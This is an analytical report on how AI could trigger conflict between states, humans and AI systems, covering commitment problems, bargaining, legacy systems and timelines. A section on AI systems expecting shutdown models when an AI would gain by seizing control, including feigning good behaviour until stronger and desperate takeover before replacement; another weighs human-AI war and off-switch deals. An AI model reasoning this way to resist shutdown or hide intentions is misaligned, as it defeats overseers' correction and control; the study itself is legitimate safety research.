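The rising country could also try to make its promises credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage over them. In the two-period example, B would only have to guarantee A slightly more than 0.2 of tomorrow's prize to prevent the war. A would also settle for an uncertain promise of 0.4, as long as it thought B was more than 50 percent likely to keep it.

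Heavy spending by the United States would not prove its good intentions, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding an early attack and would be willing to spend just as much. A public promise is better in principle, since breaking it damages a country's reputation. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that had become far stronger than all of them.

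A penalty that looks enormous today may also seem trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Even a sincere promise may not last, because new leaders could take office or current leaders could change their minds once they had the power to dominate. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that any single measure available now would be enough, but they think a combination might be.

Their nearer-term proposals include continuing diplomacy and appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave, though current training methods do not reliably make models follow these documents. Congress could tighten its control over secret weapons programs and military action. The law would need careful wording, because an earlier bill covered only combat operations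 expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over sooner. Some of these steps could backfire. For example, announcing new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were about to appear.

More speculative measures would give the United States something to lose or take away its ability to attack. It could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. In the two-period example, B gains 0.4 tomorrow by breaking its promise, so a deposit worth more than that to B would give it a reason to keep the promise. This would work only if the deposit kept its value as B grew richer and B could not take it back by force.

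The country could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. These would have to make up most of its arsenal, and it would have to be impossible to trick them into detecting a false attack or missing a real one. Making missiles that don't work inside a rival's borders would be simpler, because each missile would only need to detect its own location. A device could also automatically disable important American assets if it detected an American first strike, but an enemy might trigger it with false evidence, and the United States could build new systems without it.

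Patell and Guest concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure both that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure of both, since a modest increase in its confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. A promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up. But the stronger guarantees depend on methods that do not yet exist for verifying AI systems and weapons. Special chips that could limit what an AI learns to do might take several years to develop, and the shift in power might come first.

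### AI systems that expect their operators to shut them down

An AI system may also have limited time to act if its operators plan to turn it off or replace it with a newer model. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines when such a system would gain by seizing control from humans. In the paper's model, the AI receives 1 unit of reward at each step while it is running. Humans have a fixed chance of shutting it down at each step, after which it receives nothing. If it takes over, it gives up one step's reward and incurs a one-time penalty, but nobody can shut it down afterward.

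The answer depends on how much the AI values future rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, it values a reward one step away 99 percent as much as the same reward now. The table shows what the AI expects from each choice.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of staying under human control | Value of takeover, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 1% | 50.25 | 99 |
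| **0.9** | 10% | 5.26 | 9 |
| **0.5** | 50% | 1.33 | 1 |

The most patient AI would take over if its losses from doing so were below 48.75, while the least patient would not do so even with no losses. Saklakov concludes that nearly any patient AI whose goals do not penalize harming humans will have an incentive to take over. An AI that cared enough about human control would have no such incentive, because its own values would make the losses too great.

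This conclusion assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown and the cost were 1, the most patient AI would rebel only if its chance of success were above about 52 percent. Early AI systems will probably have much worse odds, which makes them less likely to rebel.

Waiting can also be better than attacking now, as Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose the most patient AI has a 30 percent chance of success now but will have a 90 percent chance in ten steps. Attacking now is worth about 29, never attacking about 50, and waiting ten steps to attack about 81, allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. An AI whose power is growing, like B, has a reason to behave well until it is stronger.

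An AI that expects its operators to replace it soon is in A's position. If the chance of shutdown at each step rose from 1 to 50 percent, staying under human control would be worth only about 2 to the most patient AI, so it would try to take over even if its chance of success were only 3 percent. Developers often replace their models during the transitional period, so this could lead to many desperate attempts. Most would fail and warn people about the danger, but one success might cause a catastrophe.

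Saklakov also assumes that the risk of shutdown stays the same however the AI behaves, although operators have less reason to shut down a system that has proved reliable. With no risk of shutdown, the most patient AI would value staying under human control at 100 and takeover at 99 at most, so it would have no reason to rebel. But operators also replace reliable models when they have better ones, so good behavior offers limited protection.

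The model's other main result is that if an AI would gain by taking over, people who understand this will want to shut it down first. Saklakov concludes that both sides will attack. Trust breaks down in this case, but whether both sides attack depends on how the AI fares if it fights back after humans have moved against it. Saklakov says only that this outcome has a low value for the AI. If it is worse than shutdown, which the model values at zero, an AI facing certain shutdown would do better to submit.

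Rendall and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which humans and an AI might each have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. They argue that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. As the side losing power, humans would then have a reason to act early against any AI whose goals they could not verify. They might attack a harmless AI by mistake, and an AI that expected this would have more reason to resist.

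Saklakov's model leaves out bargaining, which might avert conflict. Shutdown is worth nothing to the AI in the model, but operators could promise to run the system again later or to spend some resources on its goals. If the most patient AI had a 60 percent chance of a successful takeover, and attempting it lowered its payoff by 1, a reward worth about 17 to it on shutdown would make cooperation better. If takeover were certain to succeed, the reward would have to be about 96, nearly as much as the value of running forever. Operators could therefore offer AI systems much less while those systems are still weak. But an AI that accepted a deal would have no way to enforce it after shutdown, so the promise would have to bind the company's later managers, and the AI would need some way to check this while it was still running.

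## What changes while humans stay in charge and older systems stay in use?

During the transitional period, most powerful AI systems will probably have human principals (people, companies or states that can overrule, change or replace them). An AI that makes a promise on a government's behalf, for example, can keep it only as long as the government allows. The case for peace among superintelligent agents mostly assumes that each agent is free to make binding commitments. The new systems will also share the world with legacy agents, meaning older AI systems and automatic devices that stay in use but cannot disclose their intentions, commit to a deal or renegotiate one.

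### An AI that its owners can shut down

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way. Suppose Red, one of the two paperclip makers, has owners who can shut it down or alter it, while nobody controls Blue. Blue will refuse to merge if the new agent would obey Red's owners, because they could later order it to make only red clips. But if the new agent would obey nobody, Red's owners will refuse, because they would lose control of everything Red had.

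If Blue had owners too, the two groups could share control, but each way of sharing it has a drawback. Suppose either group can shut down the merged agent without the other's consent. The merger gives each side 10 clips an hour, while a war at the original odds would be worth only 6.3 to Red. But if Red's chance of winning later rose above about 86 percent, war would be worth more than 10, and Red's owners would gain by ending the merger and fighting, which is the commitment problem the merger was supposed to solve. Requiring both groups to agree to a shutdown would prevent this, but then neither group could stop a malfunctioning agent if the other objected.

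The same difficulty affects more modest agreements. A rival can read an AI's code to learn what it will do if its owners leave it alone, but the rival also needs to know what the owners will do and who they will be in five years. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both times under a different president from the one who had made the agreement.

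Dai also tentatively raised a problem for AI safety. If the ability to coordinate is an important competitive advantage, a safety method that removes it will put its users at a disadvantage. Developers would then have a reason to weaken their control over their AIs so that the AIs could make better deals.

The pressure would be weaker if all the main rivals kept their AIs under control, because none of them could then gain an advantage by merging. Governments can also sign treaties themselves and have their AIs carry them out. The right to shut an AI down can also prevent a war. For example, a cyber-defense system that answers every intrusion with a slightly larger one is much less dangerous if an official can turn it off. Human control rules out some of the most reliable agreements, but it also removes some of the ways AI systems could start a war by themselves.

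### Deals that people delay or reject

Two AI negotiators might work out a treaty in an afternoon, but the humans in charge would need much longer to approve it. The United States and Russia signed the New START nuclear arms treaty in April 2010, but the US Senate didn't approve it until December, and it took effect the following February. If AI progress were ten times faster than now, as Hendrycks and colleagues think possible, AI would advance as much during a ten-month delay as it now does in about eight years. By then, the balance of power the negotiators had assumed might no longer exist. Approval may also never come. In 1996, President Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Senate voted it down three years later.

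People sometimes reject a deal even when the alternative is worse for them. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

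Ideas of what is fair also vary. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, by Torges, cites research in which average offers by Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 percent of the money. Across 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent. A review of many such experiments found systematic cultural differences in how responders behaved but not in how proposers did, which suggests that proposers don't fully adjust to what responders will accept. Most studies of games between people from different cultures found less cooperation than in games within one culture. Torges considers this weak evidence of clashing norms, because ordinary distrust of strangers could also explain it.

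A belief in fairness can prevent a settlement when one side is much stronger. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.8, and the war would cost each side 0.15 of the prize. A would then expect 0.65 from war and B would expect 0.05, so both would do better with any split that gives B between 0.05 and 0.35. But if B's voters feel insulted by any share below one half, there will be no deal, and B will end up with 0.05 when it could have had up to 0.35. B's AI adviser may understand this and still be unable to change the outcome. But a reputation for rejecting unfair offers can discourage others from making them, so rejecting them isn't necessarily foolish over many disputes.

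*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) used laboratory bargaining games to separate the effects of private information from those of commitment problems, in which nobody can enforce a promise. Subjects fought much more often when they faced a commitment problem. When power was shifting between the players, private information made no significant difference to how often they fought. Quek found the same pattern in Japan's decision to start the Pacific War.

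The subjects risked only a few dollars, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real wars. Quek's result about private information also applies only where power is shifting, though it probably will be during the transitional period. If the result holds then, better inspection tools would do little to keep human principals from fighting unless they also helped enforce agreements.

People are not necessarily worse than AI systems at such problems. In the business deals that Yao and colleagues studied, some human sellers risked investing without a contract, while the AI sellers never did. Replacing human negotiators with such models would remove some irrational rejections, but also some of the trust that lets people cooperate without a contract.

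### Bargaining between humans and AIs

If AI systems came to control enough resources to fight, people might have to bargain with them directly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk, while much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The kind of war Goldstein describes is therefore mainly a risk during the transitional period, although people could fare even worse once AIs had no need to bargain.

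Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. No such war has ever happened, and one might be fought over computer networks, at speeds no person could follow. Goldstein gives several reasons why the two sides might disagree about the odds rather than share this uncertainty. They may analyze the same evidence differently, each has an incentive to bluff, and many people doubt that AIs could ever be independent agents.

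Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of what the winner gains. If people were certain of victory, they would demand at least 80 percent of the resources, and the AIs would settle only if they thought their own chance of winning was 25 percent or lower.

Even if both sides agreed about the odds, some of the most obvious deals would change those odds. Suppose, for example, that each side has an even chance of winning and war is worth 0.40 to the AIs. People offer them half of the resources in return for a switch that can turn them off. Once people have the switch, the AIs' chance of winning a war drops to 10 percent, and war is worth only 0.08 to them. People could then cut the AIs' share to 0.08 without provoking a fight. The AIs should therefore accept the original offer only if they think people are at least 76 percent likely to keep their word.

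Goldstein points out that giving AIs a right to improve themselves would create the same problem in reverse, because even a limited right would shift power toward them. Gradual shifts in power leave more room for bargaining, so people might do better to ask for a switch that covers one data center, show that they do not abuse it, and then ask for another. This would work only if each switch controlled a small part of the AIs' power.

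Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit once it began. In the game below, each side chooses to fight either a limited or a total war. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side's follow the same pattern.

| One side's choice | If the other side fights a limited war | If the other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited war** | 0.4 | 0 |
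| **Total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side prefers to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often reached that level of confidence without talking, by relying on what economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are conspicuous limits both sides recognize, such as a river, a national border, or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose. For example, a country that spares its enemy's cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own.

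AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory to protect. Their data centers may be inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. Biological weapons would not harm software, so a ban on them would protect only humans. Goldstein's argument leaves out that AIs trained on human writing would at least know about the limits people have observed in past wars, though this knowledge alone would not give them a reason to respect those limits.

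Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. Humans could publish a "price list" that matched each human city with a computing cluster, an idea the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear powers in 1955. They could also give AIs their own territory, for example in Antarctica, so that a dispute would have a visible border. Other proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with AIs that have property rights, and giving AIs a place in democratic politics.

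Some of these proposals conflict with one another or with other ways of keeping the peace. A state for AIs could give them a base from which to fight. Goldstein also suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they would find it hard to join forces against humanity. But AIs that cannot understand each other would also find it harder to make peace, which could make war between them more likely.

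### Agreements that ignorance makes easier

Human limitations may sometimes make agreement easier. Torges argues that today's AI developers may be better placed to prevent conflict between their systems than the more capable agents that come later, because the developers do not know which agreement would favor them.

Suppose two developers must each choose a rule for how their AIs will divide disputed resources. Under rule X, the first developer would eventually gain 3 and the second 1. Under rule Y, the gains would be reversed. If their AIs follow different rules, negotiations fail and both get nothing. If both developers know all this, each will prefer the rule that gives it more. In one equilibrium of this game, each chooses its preferred rule three times out of four, so they end up with different rules 62.5 percent of the time and each gains only 0.75 on average.

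If neither developer has any idea which rule will favor it, each expects to gain 2 from X, 2 from Y and nothing from a mismatch. They have nothing to argue about and can agree on either rule.

Torges adds that most people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and that their concern doesn't grow in proportion to very large numbers. Both tendencies should make human negotiators more eager to avoid a catastrophe than to win a larger share of space. Negotiators who don't know what the best possible deals look like also have more reason to explore and less reason to make threats over the details. Their deal may leave some gains unclaimed, but they are less likely to end up with no deal. Superintelligent agents, by contrast, could see exactly what they would lose under each rule, and Torges doubts that intelligence alone would settle the resulting argument.

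The developers could agree on compatible training methods for separate systems or build one joint system. Compatibility might also arise without a formal agreement. Two companies could release early systems that bargain badly with each other and adjust them until they bargain well, or both could use the same bargaining software from an outside supplier. Trial and error works only if the failures are small and progress is slow enough for people to learn from them.

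Torges thinks two developers may not settle on the same rule. If one is clearly ahead, it can choose a rule and the other will do best to follow. In a close race, each may choose before seeing the other's choice. And if they release new systems repeatedly, each may hold out for its favorite rule, hoping the other will switch.

The argument seriously challenges the claim that early agents are simply worse at making peace, but it applies only to a particular kind of ignorance. Ignorance helps when neither developer knows which rule will favor it, but not when two governments disagree about who would win a war, because each may then expect to do well by fighting. The helpful kind may also disappear as the technology matures and the leading company starts to see which rules suit its system. Developers would therefore have to agree early, and governments would later have to leave the agreement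 unchanged.

### What the United States and China have said about human control

In 2024 the leaders of the two leading AI powers, President Biden and President Xi, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Even this statement took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was not a formal agreement.

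Presidents Trump and Xi seem to have gone further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, but the evidence is an official's spoken account. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

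China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi calls on both countries to communicate about the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents this call as Xi's own position, not as something the two leaders agreed. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

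Some related commitments exist in writing. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing and communicating during crises "as soon as possible". These are arrangements for talking, and neither country has accepted much beyond them. Both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

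Bessent's wording is also vague. A human is "involved" in a decision whether they have ten seconds to approve an AI's list of targets or spend a week examining alternatives. The agreement seems to cover only major military actions, although a minor one could start a chain of retaliation. And a rival cannot easily tell whether a person or a program gave an order. The promise could still be useful without verification, because each government has its own reasons not to let software start a war. But it would do little to reassure a government that suspects the other of cheating.

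### Old systems that stay in use

An agreement to keep people in charge also has to cover machines that earlier governments installed. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear retaliation system that entered service in the mid-1980s and was nicknamed Dead Hand in the West. Most accounts describe it as only partly automatic. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected signs of nuclear explosions and could not reach the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

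Perimeter was meant to be stabilizing. Leaders who trusted it did not need to launch their missiles at the first report of an attack, because retaliation would follow even if they died. But a fully automatic version would have had no person to accept an apology halfway through a crisis, or to doubt the sensors when they were wrong.

Warning systems have been wrong several times. In 1979 a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet missile attack. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles reported. Perimeter would not have fired on that evidence, since no explosions had occurred, but a simpler device connected to the satellites could have.

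Armed forces also keep software for a long time. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sent messages to its nuclear forces. It had good reasons to keep the old equipment, which was reliable and which hackers could not reach over the internet. Commanders may have similar reasons to keep an AI system they have tested for years instead of adopting a more capable one that they understand less well, so legacy agents can stay in use long after better replacements exist.

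Anyone can save and run a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot recall those copies or update them all so that they can make verified deals. Nobody has a complete list of who holds a published model, whereas a military can at least find and retire its own old systems.

Even a modest share of legacy agents would affect many encounters. If 20 percent of agents are legacy agents that cannot take part in verified deals, 36 percent of random pairs would include at least one (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). Agreements among larger groups would be affected more often, since 67 percent of random groups of five would include at least one legacy agent.

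Suppose a pairing has a 0.1 percent chance of ending in serious conflict if both agents can make verified deals, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. The 36 percent of pairings that include a legacy agent would then produce about 85 percent of the conflicts. If the share of legacy agents dropped from 20 to 5 percent, the total number of conflicts would fall by more than half. Legacy agents would then be involved in only about 10 percent of pairings but still about half of the conflicts.

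Real encounters are not random, so the problem could be smaller or larger. An outdated AI that schedules deliveries will probably never start a war, however many copies exist. But an outdated agent in a nuclear command system matters out of proportion to its share of the total. If two of the nine nuclear-armed states relied on such agents, 15 of the 36 possible pairs of those states would include at least one that did.

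### Containing, buying out or insuring against legacy agents

Newer AI systems might be able to prevent conflict with legacy agents even if they cannot negotiate with them. The simplest method would be containment. An old device usually follows fixed rules, so a more capable system that knew those rules could avoid setting it off. This depends on knowing that the device exists. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter nuclear retaliation system secret, and it became widely known in the West only in the 1990s.

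A newer AI could also act as an intermediary between a legacy agent and the outside world, checking incoming warnings, blocking orders that broke an agreement, and negotiating with other systems on the agent's behalf. Leskelä notes that in some models of cooperation, agents that connect others who cannot otherwise communicate receive a larger share of the gains, so newer systems might have an incentive to take this role. But the legacy agent's owner would have to let the newer system block its weapons, and a government that kept an old system because it distrusted new AI would be the least likely to agree.

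Containing open-weight models is harder because their users can remove any safeguard. The main protection is that stronger systems should usually be able to detect and defeat weaker ones, especially if they have far more computing power. However, a weaker system might still cause a war. It could attack one country's power grid and leave evidence blaming a rival, and the two governments might start fighting before their stronger systems traced the attack to the AI.

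Paying owners to retire their systems could work when the systems are easy to count. Suppose an old automatic weapon has a 1 percent chance each year of causing damage worth 100 to others. They expect to lose 1 a year, or 20 over two decades, so they should be willing to pay up to 20 to be rid of it. If its owner values it at 5, any price between 5 and 20 would leave both sides better off. The United States did something similar after the Cold War, when it paid to dismantle many former Soviet weapons and bought uranium from Russian warheads to use as reactor fuel.

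A buyout can fail because each country that would benefit wants the others to pay for it. A high price may also encourage owners to build more dangerous devices to sell. Owners may want protection in return, which brings back the commitment problem. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, partly in return for assurances from Russia and others that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control over those weapons, but other governments may still conclude that it got too little for them. A buyout makes little sense for published AI models, because a seller can keep a copy.

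Insurance could give owners a reason to retire old systems without negotiation. An insurer that covered the weapon in the example would have to charge at least 1 a year. An owner who gained less than that from the weapon would do better to replace it. This could work well for trading programs, delivery drones and other civilian systems whose accidents are expensive but limited. Insurance cannot cover a nuclear war, which would destroy the insurer along with its customers, and ordinary policies usually exclude war anyway.

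States could agree in advance how to respond to a legacy agent's mistake. The country responsible would report it immediately, open its records and pay compensation, and the victim would hold off retaliating while it investigated. The first messages could go through the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China planned in September. But such an agreement would give an attacker a reason to disguise a deliberate strike as a legacy agent's mistake. Compensation would remove that incentive only if it exceeded anything the attacker could gain, and it could not do so if the strike would destroy the country owed the money.

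## How long would the dangerous period last?

The transitional period could last a few years or several decades. AI progress largely determines when it starts, but its end also depends on treaties, equipment and governments' willingness to let rivals check their systems, which may all change much more slowly than AI does.

### Three clocks

Three dates determine how long the danger lasts. The start date is when AI can first enable a catastrophic conflict. The frontier date is when the best AI systems can make verified, binding deals with each other. The end date is when every powerful party can make such deals. Progress toward these dates happens at different speeds, because a research breakthrough may take weeks while a national legislature takes years to approve a treaty.

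If the dates were 2028, 2031 and 2040, the frontier date for the best systems would come three years into a twelve-year transitional period. An observer who watched only the leading laboratories might miss the danger that remained after 2031, when the two leading powers could still end up at war with a nuclear-armed state that had no AI system they could verify.

Chemical weapons show how long the last step can take. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes detailed inspections, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile only in 2023, and North Korea and Egypt have never joined. Copying verification software is much easier than destroying nerve agents, so AI treaties could spread faster. But each government would still have to agree to let its rivals inspect its AI systems, and to retire or contain its older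 AI agents.

The dangerous period can also last longer as AI gets cheaper. A small state that threatens nobody in 2028 might by 2035 have AI that can help it design a dangerous virus. The state would then count as a powerful party, and the danger would continue until it could make binding deals too.

The start date is uncertain because it depends on how the dangerous period is defined. Under a loose definition, the period has already begun, because nuclear-armed militaries use AI for intelligence analysis. Under a stricter one, it begins when AI makes a catastrophic war substantially more likely, for example by rapidly shifting the balance of power. The stricter definition is more useful here, since the loose one would count dangers that existed long before AI.

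### How yearly risks add up

If the risk of catastrophic conflict is h each year, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − h for one year and (1 − h)^n for n years. The chance of at least one conflict in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^n.

A risk of 5 percent a year for four years adds up to 18.5 percent, slightly less than the risk from a single year at 20 percent. A risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to 18 percent over 200 years.

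A short period can therefore hold most of the risk only if the yearly risk afterwards is very low. Suppose the risk is 5 percent a year during a four-year transition and then falls to 0.1 percent. Even after this fiftyfold drop, the next 200 years would be almost as dangerous as the transition, and the risk over the next 1,000 years would be 63 percent. The yearly risk has to keep falling for the early period to hold most of the risk over such long stretches. If it started at 0.1 percent after the transition and halved every 50 years, the total risk from then on would never exceed 10 percent.

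The formula treats h as a single known number. If the yearly risk is instead equally likely to be zero or 10 percent, it averages 5 percent, and the total over four years is 17 percent, close to the earlier figure. Over 20 years the total is 44 percent, whereas a steady 5 percent would give 64 percent. Projecting an average rate over a long period therefore overstates the total risk when the true rate is unknown. Four peaceful years would also be evidence that the risk is zero, lowering the chance that it is 10 percent a year from 50 to about 40 percent.

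### How fast is AI improving?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

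The size of the speedup is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, unlike the task of persuading a rival that a promise is sincere.

Even doubling the rate of AI progress would require a much larger change in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress depends on both algorithms and computing power. If the extra progress comes only from algorithms, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and computing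 power for experiments follows its previous trend, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or roughly four to nine times.

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labor has increased about tenfold so far. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But researchers still need computers to test their ideas, so the tenfold increase in labor has only doubled the rate of progress. This is a reason to treat the extrapolation with caution.

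These findings led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* story, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have lasted from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to its own progress was five months ahead of the story. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with only the world's best human researchers. In August, the most bullish member of the team had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

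A larger panel expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047. The panel answered before METR published its findings. The survey's milestone is also much broader than automating AI research, so AI could do that in 2027 and still take years to match the best lawyers and diplomats.

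Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

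Most forecasters were wrong about what AI could do by now, but they correctly expected it to have no large effect on economic output or employment. If military and diplomatic institutions change as slowly as the economy, the frontier date could arrive surprisingly early while the end date remains far off.

### What could slow progress down?

The speed of an AI takeoff depends heavily on how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the generation time. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they are trying to double. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The model predicts infinite speed after four years.

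No real system will reach that point, because each round takes some minimum time. Suppose no doubling could take less than three months. After four years, the computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed would then increase 16-fold each year. That growth is still very rapid, but it is steady enough for people to plan for. Ord expects AI progress to follow a similar path, speeding up as machines replace human researchers, continuing for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then leveling off.

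An AI might improve the software tools around it in seconds and the training process for its successor in months, but replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The fast feedback loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He also proves that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will explode, so a doubling at one company is compatible with several futures.

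The length of the dangerous period also depends on where AI progress levels off. Much recent progress comes from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord warns that performance may stall on other tasks. A computer can easily check whether a simulated cyberattack succeeded, but not whether another AI will keep a promise for ten years. If AI became good at cyberattacks but never at predicting whether other AIs would keep their promises, it could enable catastrophic conflict without ever reaching the frontier date, and the transitional period would have no natural end.

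Sceptics mostly emphasize what happens outside the laboratory. Fearon, for example, argued that slow procurement would keep military power from growing as fast as AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a broader version of this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adapt slowly. Their essay predates the acceleration at Anthropic, but the lack of large economic effects so far fits their argument.

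Rules and testing cause further delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A system for verifying an AI treaty would face harder tests than a vaccine, because experts from rival countries would need time to try to defeat it.

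These bottlenecks would delay some developments more than others. Factories and training would hold back a drone army, but a cyberweapon is software and needs neither. Treaty verification may need special chips, inspectors and the consent of several governments. Slow institutions might therefore do little to delay the start of the dangerous period but postpone its end by years.

### Is a faster transition safer?

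The simplest argument for a fast transition is that fewer dangerous years mean less risk. If the yearly risk is 5 percent, the total risk is 18.5 percent over four years but 9.75 percent over two.

That argument holds if the danger comes from events that happen at a fixed rate, such as border disputes that would arise anyway. But AI progress itself may cause many of the crises. If each major advance creates one dangerous moment, doubling the speed of progress puts the same number of moments into half the time. The yearly risk rises to about 9.75 percent, and the total stays at 18.5 percent. If leaders also handle each crisis worse because they have less time, the yearly risk might rise to 15 percent. The total over two years would then be about 28 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the slower transition.

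MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that leaders might handle crises worse because technology would advance much faster while people still thought and talked at their usual speed. They argue that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans, and that this will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They compare this with a version of the past century in which technology advanced as it did but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

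If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". Better technology would not speed up every crisis tenfold, since Soviet ships would still have needed days to reach Cuba. But a crisis that began with AI systems attacking computer networks could develop that quickly.

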